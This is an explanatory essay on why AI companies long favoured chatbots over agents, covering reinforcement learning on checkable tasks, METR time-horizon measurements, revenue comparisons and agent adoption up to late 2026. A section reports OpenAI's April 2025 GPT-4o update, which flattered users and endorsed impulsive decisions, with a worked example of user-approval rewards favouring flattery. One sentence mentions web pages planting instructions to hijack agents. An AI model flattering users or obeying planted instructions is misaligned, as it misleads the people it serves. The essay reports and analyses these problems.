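1. The model receives the faulty code and a set of tools, and makes a number of separate attempts at a repair.
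2. A program runs the code's tests after each attempt. The attempt earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail.
3. Training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
4. The process repeats with other bugs, many thousands of times.

No person has to read the attempts, which removes most of the labelling work that would have taken millennia for week-long projects. A successful attempt may also include a mistake that the model corrects, and training then reinforces the correction along with the rest of the attempt. Training on rankings of polished replies gives a model little practice at recovering from mistakes.

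The method resembles what OpenAI tried with Universe in 2016, but training no longer starts from random key presses. A language model that can already interpret an airline's booking form might complete it one time in ten, so at least one of 16 attempts would succeed about 81% of the time.

Reasoning before acting also helped. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it commits to a reply or a tool call, which gives it a chance to catch errors, such as using the wrong month when the user said May. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had a time horizon of about 40 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT. Other things changed between GPT-4 and o1, so the whole difference can't be attributed to reasoning. But the increase is consistent with the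 finding in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that thinking lets a model carry out much longer tasks in one go.

To train on whole jobs, a model needs an environment to practise in, typically a copy of some software, a set of tasks and a program that checks the results. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) described a supply chain of companies building environments to teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. These environments also reduce the shortage of recorded data, because the model generates its own record of acting on a computer.

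Tools improved at the same time. In June 2023 OpenAI released models that it had trained to write tool calls in a set format, which made broken or invented commands less common. Better harnesses also helped, but they are unlikely to explain most of the rise in the time horizons METR measured. METR ran most models with the same standard harness, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and those models' time horizons still grew from minutes to hours.

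Some evidence suggests that checkable tasks in particular made the difference. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that capabilities had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily verify an answer. It found no acceleration on a test called WeirdML V2, where models had no access to external tools, though it had little earlier data for comparison. This pattern fits the idea that reinforcement learning drove the gains. But the companies also deliberately targeted these subjects, so the money they spent on them could also explain it.

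### How long a task can agents finish now?

By early 2026 METR's test was becoming too easy to measure the best agents accurately. In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of long ones from 14 to 31. METR (2026) acknowledged that even the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to establish an upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

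*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update of 20 November 2026, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

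A week is a remarkable result for a kind of system that was failing at four-minute tasks in 2023, but METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer can score all of them, none involves dealing with other agents, and very few punish mistakes. METR says much the same, and adds that its human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, who might take far longer than a colleague who knows the code.

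There are also few tasks for the range of lengths they have to cover. In a research note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) said that the choice of tasks alone could often double or halve an estimate.

Results from inside AI companies are much lower than those on METR's test. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13% in March, according to TechRadar. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. On METR's test, Mythos Preview reached 80% reliability on four-hour tasks. Some of this gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and an expert at OpenAI does the same work up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers,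 by METR's estimate. Naam argues that this difference in speed can't explain the whole gap, and that the messiness of real work accounts for much of the rest.

Both sets of figures can be right. METR's estimate is better evidence of what a model can do when someone has fully specified the task and a program can check the result, while the company data better show what happens when a researcher gives a model the next task on their list.

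### What still stops them

Very high reliability is still hard to achieve and nearly as hard to measure. Much useful work requires an agent to succeed at least 99% of the time, but nobody can say with much confidence how long a task an agent could complete that reliably. Ord found that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well gave estimates of this length that differed by a factor of 20. Security is another obstacle, because a web page can contain instructions meant to hijack an agent that reads it.

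Models have improved less at work that calls for judgement than at coding. In METR's November tests, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

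Cost is now less of a problem for short jobs than for ambitious ones. In 2026 METR compared the cost of using people and agents to speed up the training of a small language model. With people, each 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500, though this estimate is very uncertain. Agents were better value up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Beyond that, extra money bought more improvement when spent on people. The Decoder added that newer models might change these results.

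Patel considers agents' inability to learn on the job the main barrier. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel objects that another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that every job involves hundreds of small skills like this, many of which change from day to day. He argues that a person picks up these skills from a few corrections, while building a training environment for each would cost more than it was worth.

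Patel sees the market in training environments as a sign of the problem. If models could soon learn Excel by using it, companies would have little reason to pay to teach it in advance. This may go too far, because teaching a common tool once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, as Patel accepts for browsers and terminals. The argument is much stronger for knowledge that exists in only one workplace. A harness can save notes from one job and add them to the prompt for the next, but this only helps if someone or something wrote down the right lesson. In a chat, the person who knows how a particular laboratory prepares its slides is already there and can explain it when it matters.

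## What commercial pressures kept labs and startups on chatbots?

Keeping a person in the conversation made up for the model's weaknesses and also made the product easier to sell. In 2023, a company with a capable language model could immediately offer a chatbot to almost anyone, but an agent that failed most of its tasks had few potential buyers. It is hard to know how much this mattered because companies seldom publish why they choose one product over another. The best evidence is a large study of OpenAI's users and a leaked OpenAI memo.

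### One text box for every task

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that by July 2025, 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending it 18 billion messages, or fewer than four per person per day. Six of the seven researchers worked at OpenAI and had data that outsiders lacked. They used a language model to classify about 1.1 million messages from the consumer plans, so that no person had to read them.

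Nearly 80% of ChatGPT use was for practical guidance (such as tutoring or a fitness plan), looking up information, or writing. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, criticise or translate their own text. Computer programming, the first field in which agents worked well, made up only 4.2% of messages.

A single chatbot can work as a tutor, a translator and an editor, while a company that sold these separately would have to design, advertise and maintain three products. Users also find new uses on their own. Someone who opens ChatGPT to plan a trip to Lisbon may come back for help with a job application, and OpenAI doesn't have to build or advertise anything extra.

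A free chatbot also spreads without a sales force, because anyone can try it in a minute without asking an employer. An agent that handles a company's travel needs access to the company's calendars and payment cards, so the seller usually has to pass a security review first. In the year to June 2025, ChatGPT messages unrelated to work grew eightfold, from 238 million a day to 1.9 billion, while work messages grew a little over threefold.

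That shift came mainly from existing users bringing more of their private lives to ChatGPT, rather than from new users with different interests. OpenAI strengthened the habit by letting the chatbot draw on earlier conversations and stored facts about the user. Anyone who switched to a competitor would have to explain details such as their job and their children's ages again.

Pricing gave OpenAI another reason to prefer short exchanges. In October 2025 only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic targets gigantic $26 billion in revenue by the end of 2026*. Those who did mostly paid a flat $20 or $200 a month. With a flat price, every extra step the model takes adds to the company's costs but not to its income. A 50-step job with GPT-4 cost about $12 at list prices, so two jobs a month would have cost more than a $20 subscription. OpenAI's own costs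 were presumably lower, but an agent was still much more expensive to include in a subscription than a chat.

The incentive reverses when a business customer pays by the token, because an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls brings in far more revenue than a chatbot that answers one question. A company that earned most of its revenue from consumer subscriptions therefore had less to gain from agents than one that sold access to its models.

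In 2025, ChatGPT's usage data would have given OpenAI a good reason to improve the chatbot's answers. 49% of messages asked for information or advice, compared with about 40% that asked ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task. Requests for information and advice were also growing faster and got better ratings from users. But the data can't show that people preferred chatbots to agents, because few people ask a chatbot to pay for a flight when they know it can't.

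### How users' ratings train the model

A popular chatbot gives its developer a huge amount of user feedback on its replies. After ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI no longer had to rely on hired labellers alone, because users could rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and sometimes chose between two replies shown side by side.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

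A simplified calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the total reward for a reply is

R = (1 − w)m + wu,

where m is the score from the main signal, u is the score for user approval, and w is the weight on user approval. Someone planning the Lisbon trip proposes changing planes in Madrid in 35 minutes. An honest reply warns that they will probably miss the connection, and scores 0.8 on the main signal but only 0.3 on approval. A flattering reply praises the clever route and scores 0.6 and 0.9. With no weight on approval, the honest reply wins. At w = 0.25 the two replies tie at 0.675, and with any greater weight, training favours the flattery. The user clicks long before reaching Madrid, so the missed connection never affects the rating.

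OpenAI's checks before the launch had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no formal test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the good user results. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

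The commercial temptation to keep using such feedback was strong. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, quotes someone who had worked on GPT-4o calling the method's effect on daily users a "wow" bump. Another passage from the article, copied out by the blogger ziyunli, gives OpenAI's internal name for the method, "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that had a lot of this training improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

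So a model could become much more popular without becoming much more capable. GPT-4o is only one example, and it doesn't show that learning from users' preferences made the model worse at hard problems. OpenAI was also training its reasoning models on checkable results at the time. But as its chatbot grew, OpenAI got more ratings of single replies rather than finished jobs.

### The code red of December 2025

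On 1 December 2025, Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo that declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT. He wanted the company to pause side projects such as its video generator, Sora, for eight weeks. He proposed to improve the chatbot partly through "better use of user signals", the kind of feedback that had contributed to the trouble in April. According to Schechner and colleagues, OpenAI now believed it had dealt with the worst of the side effects.

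Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, as Tangermann noted in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. On LM Arena, users compare two models' replies to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The votes mainly measure how well a model pleases people in conversation, which is a poor guide to whether it could book a trip.

The Associated Press (2025) reported that the memo delayed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. Pulse prepared updates for users without waiting for a question, so it was already a step away from the chatbot. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) described the delayed work more broadly as "autonomous AI agents". But *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that the delays affected agents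 less than advertising and shopping features. OpenAI also kept improving its coding agent and released new Codex models in December and February.

The main threat was Google, which had released Gemini 3 about two weeks before the memo and beaten OpenAI's best model on several tests. Its Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million by the autumn. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, but visits to its website fell in November, the second monthly fall of 2025. Kahn and colleagues also reported rumours that several of OpenAI's large training runs that year had produced no improvement over earlier models.

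OpenAI was also worried about business customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 40% of the business market and OpenAI 27%. OpenAI disputed the figures and pointed out that Menlo had invested in Anthropic. A week after the memo, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, acknowledged a gap in its products. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘code red’ will force the company to focus* that OpenAI had ChatGPT for individuals and programming interfaces for developers, but too little in between, such as assistants that employees could direct and that worked inside a company's own systems. Lightcap added that OpenAI was investing more in long, complex tasks, so some of its leaders were trying to build better agents for businesses even during the code red.

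OpenAI had planned to end the code red in late January with a second big release, after GPT-5.2 in December. The Mainstream's *OpenAI ends ‘code red’ focus on ChatGPT*, citing the journalist Alex Heath, reported that it lasted until the company released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Its start and end dates put the general pause at just over three months, though the article says nearly four. Individual projects may have restarted earlier or later.

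By February, ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to Business Today (2026). Altman had got much of what he wanted, but new models and features arrived at the same time, so it is unclear how much the change of priorities contributed.

OpenAI's code red is the best documented case of a lab putting chat ahead of agents, and its effect on agents looks modest. The pause affected consumer products most, and much of the work on ChatGPT went into models that agents could also use. The code red ended with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI sold partly as an agent. Fortune (2026) called the model's ability to operate a computer and carry out multi-step tasks one of its most significant features for businesses.

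The effect on research is less clear. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, said that long-term research groups had carried on as before. But *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which ten current and former employees described resources moving from long-term research to ChatGPT. Jerry Tworek, who had led the development of the reasoning model o1, left OpenAI in January to pursue research he considered hard to do there. Simo had an interest in playing down the disruption, and former employees may have had an interest in exaggerating it.

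### Selling to consumers or to businesses

Anthropic had chatbots too, but it depended on them much less. Jacobs reported in *OpenAI's hype vs Anthropic's strategy* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses in October 2025, compared with roughly 30% of OpenAI's. OpenAI was still much larger, with annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) of about $13 billion, while Anthropic's was $7 billion.

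Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion three months later, which led OpenAI to rethink its strategy, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026). By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI in actual sales.

| 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $5.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
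| April to June | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| July to September | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Nine months | $22.4 billion | $33.2 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from its stock-market filing, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, with the first quarter calculated by subtraction. OpenAI has not published its accounts, so its figures come from information obtained by The Information and repeated in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*.

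Most of Anthropic's revenue came from a small number of large customers. In the first half of 2026, customers who spent at least $100,000 a year provided 74% of it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. There were more than 11,900 of these customers by September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Far fewer ordinary people used Claude than ChatGPT. The research firm Emarketer expected 5.4% of American internet users to use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*.

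In its IPO filing, Anthropic credited part of its growth to products for complex tasks, including its coding agent Claude Code and its office agent Claude Cowork. It also said it aimed to move beyond conversational AI, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. That was a remarkable sum for a product launched the year before, but well under a third of the company's total revenue at the time. The total is a poor measure of how much people were paying for agents, because other customers used Anthropic's models in their own products, some of which were agents and some chatbots.

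OpenAI's recovery fits the idea that agents had become the better business. Its sales grew about 18% in the second quarter and 49% in the third, slightly faster than Anthropic's 47%. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Surpasses $40B Revenue Run Rate* linked July's growth to Codex and ChatGPT Work, but also to subscriptions and advertising. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), Altman told TIME in August that OpenAI had made "missteps" in product direction and fallen behind in pretraining, the text-prediction stage of training.

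If Altman is right about pretraining, OpenAI might have lost ground to Anthropic even with the same products. The two companies also differed in their skill at coding, their reputation for safety and their deals with cloud providers, any of which could have affected sales. Comparing revenue alone can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of focusing on consumers or businesses.

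OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures aren't fully comparable either. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, including the cloud company's share. Annualised figures are even less reliable, because the two companies calculate them differently. Investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI overestimated its annualised revenue by about $20 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

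Chat was also the better bet for revenue for about three years. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was still nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Agents became a very large business only once they were reliable enough to finish useful work, so a company that had bet everything on them in 2023 would have needed enough money to last until then.

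### Startups that rented a model

Most startups could not afford to train a leading language model, so they built products on other companies' models. Jasper, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-3 to write marketing copy, and investors valued it at $1.5 billion in October 2022. ChatGPT came out the next month and did much of the same work for free. Jasper laid off staff the following summer.

Renting a model also pushed startups towards chat. In March 2023 OpenAI began selling access to the model behind ChatGPT through a programming interface that took a list of messages and returned the next one. In a few days, two programmers could use this interface to build a chatbot that answered questions about a law firm's documents. To build an agent, they would have had to write a harness and deal with the model's frequent failures, with little ability to retrain it.

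Investors also wanted evidence that people would use a product, which a chatbot could provide within weeks. An agent that handles insurance claims might need months of work with one insurer before anyone knew whether it was reliable, which was a serious disadvantage for a company with 18 months of money left.

### Startups that trained their own

Adept is the clearest example of a startup that tried to build agents from the beginning. David Luan, formerly of OpenAI and Google, founded it in 2022 with colleagues including two of the transformer's inventors. That September it demonstrated ACT-1, a model that operated a web browser from typed requests. ACT-1 could search a property website for a suitable house or enter a new contact in a sales database. Adept raised more than $400 million but never had a widely used product.

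In June 2024 Luan and much of Adept's team moved to Amazon, which also licensed the company's technology. Adept said that its original plan, to build both general models and an agent for businesses, would have required a great deal of fundraising effort. Agents were still unreliable at the time, which probably made it harder to raise money.

Two well-known chatbot companies also lost their leaders to larger firms in 2024, so Adept's fate is weak evidence that investors punished it for not making a chatbot. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion and offered Pi, a friendly chatbot with around a million daily users. In March its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff left for Microsoft. Character.AI, where users talked to invented characters, had roughly 20 million monthly users. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google in August in a deal reportedly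 worth $2.7 billion, and the company began to rely more on other firms' models.

All three companies faced the cost of training their own large models. Inflection and Character.AI had found an audience but still couldn't easily pay for the next generation of models. Their histories are better evidence of how expensive it was to compete with Google and OpenAI than of the merits of chat.

### Cursor and Cognition

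Two startups did well selling programmers products that weren't chatbots. One was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model. It first offered features such as predicting a programmer's next edit, and later added an agent that could change many files by itself. Its annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in 2025 to $2 billion by early 2026, according to Sacra's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* (2026). For most of its history Cursor relied on models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, so a startup could use another company's model and still build something other than a chatbot.

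Cursor's approach also made unreliable models less of a problem, because a programmer can reject a bad suggestion with one key, much as a chat user can ignore a bad answer. The company could therefore earn money before models became reliable and give them longer tasks as they improved.

Cognition started with an agent, Devin, which it introduced in March 2024 and called the first AI software engineer. It reported that Devin could resolve about 14% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real software faults. Early users had mixed results, and Devin completed three of the 20 tasks that the research company Answer.AI gave it around the end of that year. But Cognition kept working on Devin as the underlying models improved, and by its own account Devin's annualised revenue rose from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025.

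These examples suggest that startups could sell agents before the large companies fully committed to them, at least where a computer could check the work and customers would pay well for it. They are weaker evidence about travel, shopping or office work, where mistakes are harder to spot. Success also attracted competition from the startups' own suppliers. By February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code was earning more than Cursor, one of Anthropic's customers.

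### Why the products look alike

In May 2025, Zvi asked why the main AI companies' products were so similar. The companies were presumably giving people what they wanted, and once one had shown that a new feature worked, the others could copy it at little extra cost. Google launched a feature called Deep Research in December 2024, OpenAI launched one with the same name in February, and Anthropic had its own version by May.

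Companies have less reason to be the first to try an unusual product when competitors can copy it cheaply. A company that spends two years finding a better alternative to the chat window may have only a few months before its competitors offer the same thing to their much larger audiences. If the experiment fails, the company bears the whole cost. Adding a feature to a chatbot that already has hundreds of millions of users is much safer.

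But companies tend to copy whatever has just succeeded, which doesn't have to be a chatbot. Anthropic previewed Claude Code, a coding agent for the command line, in February 2025. OpenAI released Codex CLI in April, and Google followed with Gemini CLI in June.

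## How far have companies and users moved to agents, and what holds the rest back?

By June 2026, OpenAI's employees had largely moved their work from ChatGPT to Codex, but fewer than one in a hundred people with personal accounts had used Codex in the previous four weeks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's employees with two outside groups: individuals on personal plans, from Free to Pro, and members of organisations on Business and Enterprise plans.

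| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI workers | nearly all | 99.8% |
| Organisational users | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| Individual users | under 1% | 16.5% |

Both columns cover ChatGPT and Codex together, over the four weeks to 11 June. Automated classifiers sorted the requests, as in Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT. OpenAI supplied the data, employed four of the six authors and paid the other two, both academics, as contractors. It sells Codex, so it had an interest in showing that people were switching. But counts of users and tokens leave little room for interpretation, and the figure for individuals is not flattering to OpenAI.

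### Why token shares overstate the switch

An agent produces far more text than a chatbot because it writes a tool call for every step. The first people to adopt agents were also unusually heavy users.

The table shows that Codex produced about a fifth as many tokens as ChatGPT for individuals (16.5 divided by 83.5). If at most 1% of these individuals used Codex, the average Codex user got at least roughly 20 times as many tokens from it as the average user got from ChatGPT. The same calculation for organisations gives a factor of about ten.

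Johnston and colleagues also averaged Codex's share person by person, so that a few heavy users would not dominate the result. Engineers in outside organisations got 88.3% of their combined tokens from Codex, but the average engineer's share was only 26.8%. For example, if nine engineers each get 1,000 tokens from ChatGPT and a tenth gets 90,000 from Codex, Codex accounts for 91% of the group's tokens, but the average engineer's share is 10%. Among legal staff, the combined share was 17.6% and the average person's was 1.9%. Even at OpenAI, the average worker's share was lower than the combined share, at a little over 85%, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026).

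The share of people is also a flawed measure of how many use agents. It leaves out everyone who used Claude Code or another company's agent, and the line between ChatGPT and Codex is blurry. In the last week of the study, 21.9% of ChatGPT's turns used at least one external tool, and about 40% of Codex's turns used none. A few people were having plain conversations with Codex, and rather more were using ChatGPT for some agent-like work.

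People who used Codex began giving it longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. A language model estimated these times from a small sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI calls the thresholds directional rather than exact. The figures also don't show whether Codex completed the requests.

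In the week before 11 June, about two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran more than one agent at once. Among users inside the company, only 10.7% kept to one at a time, and nearly 29% ran five or more at once at some point.

### Agents inside the chat app

The study ended just before OpenAI offered its agents to far more people. On 9 July 2026, it merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and added ChatGPT Work, its agent for office projects. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) reported that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, over 1 million of them for something other than software. Even free users got all three modes (Chat, Work and Codex) on the desktop. OpenAI also began to retire its web browser, Atlas, and was moving the browser's functions into ChatGPT. It had been working publicly on such a "super" app since March,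 according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*.

Companies are also removing the remaining divisions between chat and agents. The Geek's *OpenAI объединит Чат и Work в настольном приложении ChatGPT* reported in November that OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT's Chat and Work tabs, and that Anthropic had already put Claude's chat and its Cowork agent on one screen in September. Someone who starts by asking about a trip to Lisbon may then have the AI book it without deciding to use an agent. More people will probably use agents as a result, and they will be harder to count.

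Personal agents have spread quickly from a small base. Meta's Muse had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within about six weeks, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said about 25% of users engaged with it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. That would be roughly 2.5 million daily users, and shopping was their most common use. By comparison, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by December, RTTNews reported. When Muse came out, agents were popular with programmers but had not yet caught on widely, according to Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026).

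OpenAI's dots could connect to over 4,000 apps at their launch in September and to more than 10,000 plug-ins and services by December. When a dot has no assigned task, it does research in the background, but it can then only read and can't send messages or control a browser, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained*.

Google was more gradual with Gemini Spark, a background agent that works in Gmail, Docs and Sheets. Android Authority reported that Google would start with trusted testers in May, then add American subscribers to its most expensive plan. In July, Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) announced Spark for a cheaper plan in Australia.

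### China's turn to agents

Chinese companies moved early on consumer agents. By February 2026, users of Alibaba's chatbot Qwen could tell it they wanted to see a film nearby, and it would suggest a cinema, book the seats and pay. Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan that month to subsidise purchases through the app, and Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan to attract people to its own chatbot, according to Xinhua's *China's tech giants jockey for super AI gateways in festival offensive*.

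Muse and other foreign products can only partly explain the latest wave of Chinese personal agents, though City News Service's *Chinese Tech Giants Advance Ambitions in AI Personal Assistants* credits them with setting it off. Qwen was taking bookings seven months before Muse existed, and City News Service also reports that ByteDance had been testing its personal assistant since April.

Office agents have many users there too. In early November, Tencent's WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and ByteDance's Doubao Work more than 8 million, by the companies' own figures. Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* reports that WorkBuddy's annualised revenue had passed $500 million, a figure Tencent projected from only seven days of sales.

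Realtid's *AI går in i en ny era* gives a much larger estimate, that over 600 million people in China have used some kind of AI agent service. This seems to include people who have ordered a coffee through an assistant, so it is a poor measure of how many give agents longer jobs. The number of daily users of office agents is a better measure, and by that measure China seems to have moved at least as far as the United States.

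### More code, but not much more software

Programmers have used agents longest, so their output gives the best early indication of what other workers might gain. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They compared three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit code alongside the developer; and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone.

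Developers who adopt a new tool may simply be starting a busy period. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who was also active on the matching date and had been about as active as the adopter over the previous 12 weeks. Using the earlier year also avoided comparing adopters with people who were already secretly using AI. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

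Their main measure was commits, the bundles of related changes that developers record as they work. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. The effect was much smaller further along the path to finished software:

| Output | Level with all three tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
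| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and interactive agents raised them by 20%. Together these account for almost all of the increase, so autonomous agents seem to have added very few releases by the time of the study.

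Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the people who still have to review code and prepare releases. They model each stage as a combination of what comes from the stage before, X, and human effort, H, and estimate that the two are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both start at 1 and have equal weight (the weights are only for illustration), output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

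Doubling X while H stays at 1 raises output by 21%, and making X infinite raises it by only 26%. If a team's agents could write unlimited code, the team would finish about a quarter more work at that stage, unless its reviewers became faster or the team needed fewer of them.

More releases don't guarantee more use either. The researchers tracked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps rose but their total use in the first three months after release did not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

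Most of the GitHub data comes from public projects, and the marketplaces leave out software that companies write for themselves. An agent that automates one firm's invoices could save it a lot of money without appearing in any of these figures. Still, the study gives managers a reason to hesitate, because rearranging work around agents may be harder than buying them.

### Agents cost more to run

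Companies have limited how much people can use agents because of their cost. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, subscribers to the most expensive personal plan got 400 agent messages a month and others got 40 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Agent Can Create Your Spreadsheets and Presentations*). A year later, ChatGPT Work used up more of a user's allowance on tasks that took more work. Dots have daily caps, which OpenAI wouldn't disclose to Engadget.

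Meta, by contrast, made Muse free for most uses. Zuckerberg said that it was more expensive to provide than many of Meta's earlier products and that Meta would start charging for it sooner than usual, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings*. Meta plans to become more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year and to charge businesses a fee when Muse buys from them.

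Cost also helps explain why OpenAI's staff are so far ahead. They have no limit on how much AI they use, and its researchers use about $600 worth of tokens a day, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. That daily amount is about 30 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription.

### Access to accounts and data

Personal agents work best when users give them access to their calendars, logins and a payment method, which requires a lot of trust in a product most people have never tried.

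Employers have been wary of agents. Global News reports that some companies restrict Muse on their systems because of security concerns, and ITPro reported in late 2025 that analysts at the research firm Gartner had told companies to ban AI browsers. Such rules can keep a capable agent out of a workplace for years, because the people who set them are blamed for leaks but get little credit when an agent saves time.

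Websites may also object to agents. City News Service points out that shops and transport apps might not want another company's agent to take over their customer relationships. A travel site that shows hotel advertisements earns nothing from them when an agent buys the cheapest flight and leaves. China's largest companies have an advantage because they can often avoid negotiating with other businesses. Alibaba owns the Qwen chatbot, the shopping site it uses and a stake in its payment service.

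### Learning to delegate

A chat user can start with a vague question and use the replies to work out what they want. Someone who gives an agent a whole job has to say at the start what the result should look like and what the agent mustn't do, and then be able to judge work they didn't watch. Many people have never had to delegate like this, even to human colleagues.

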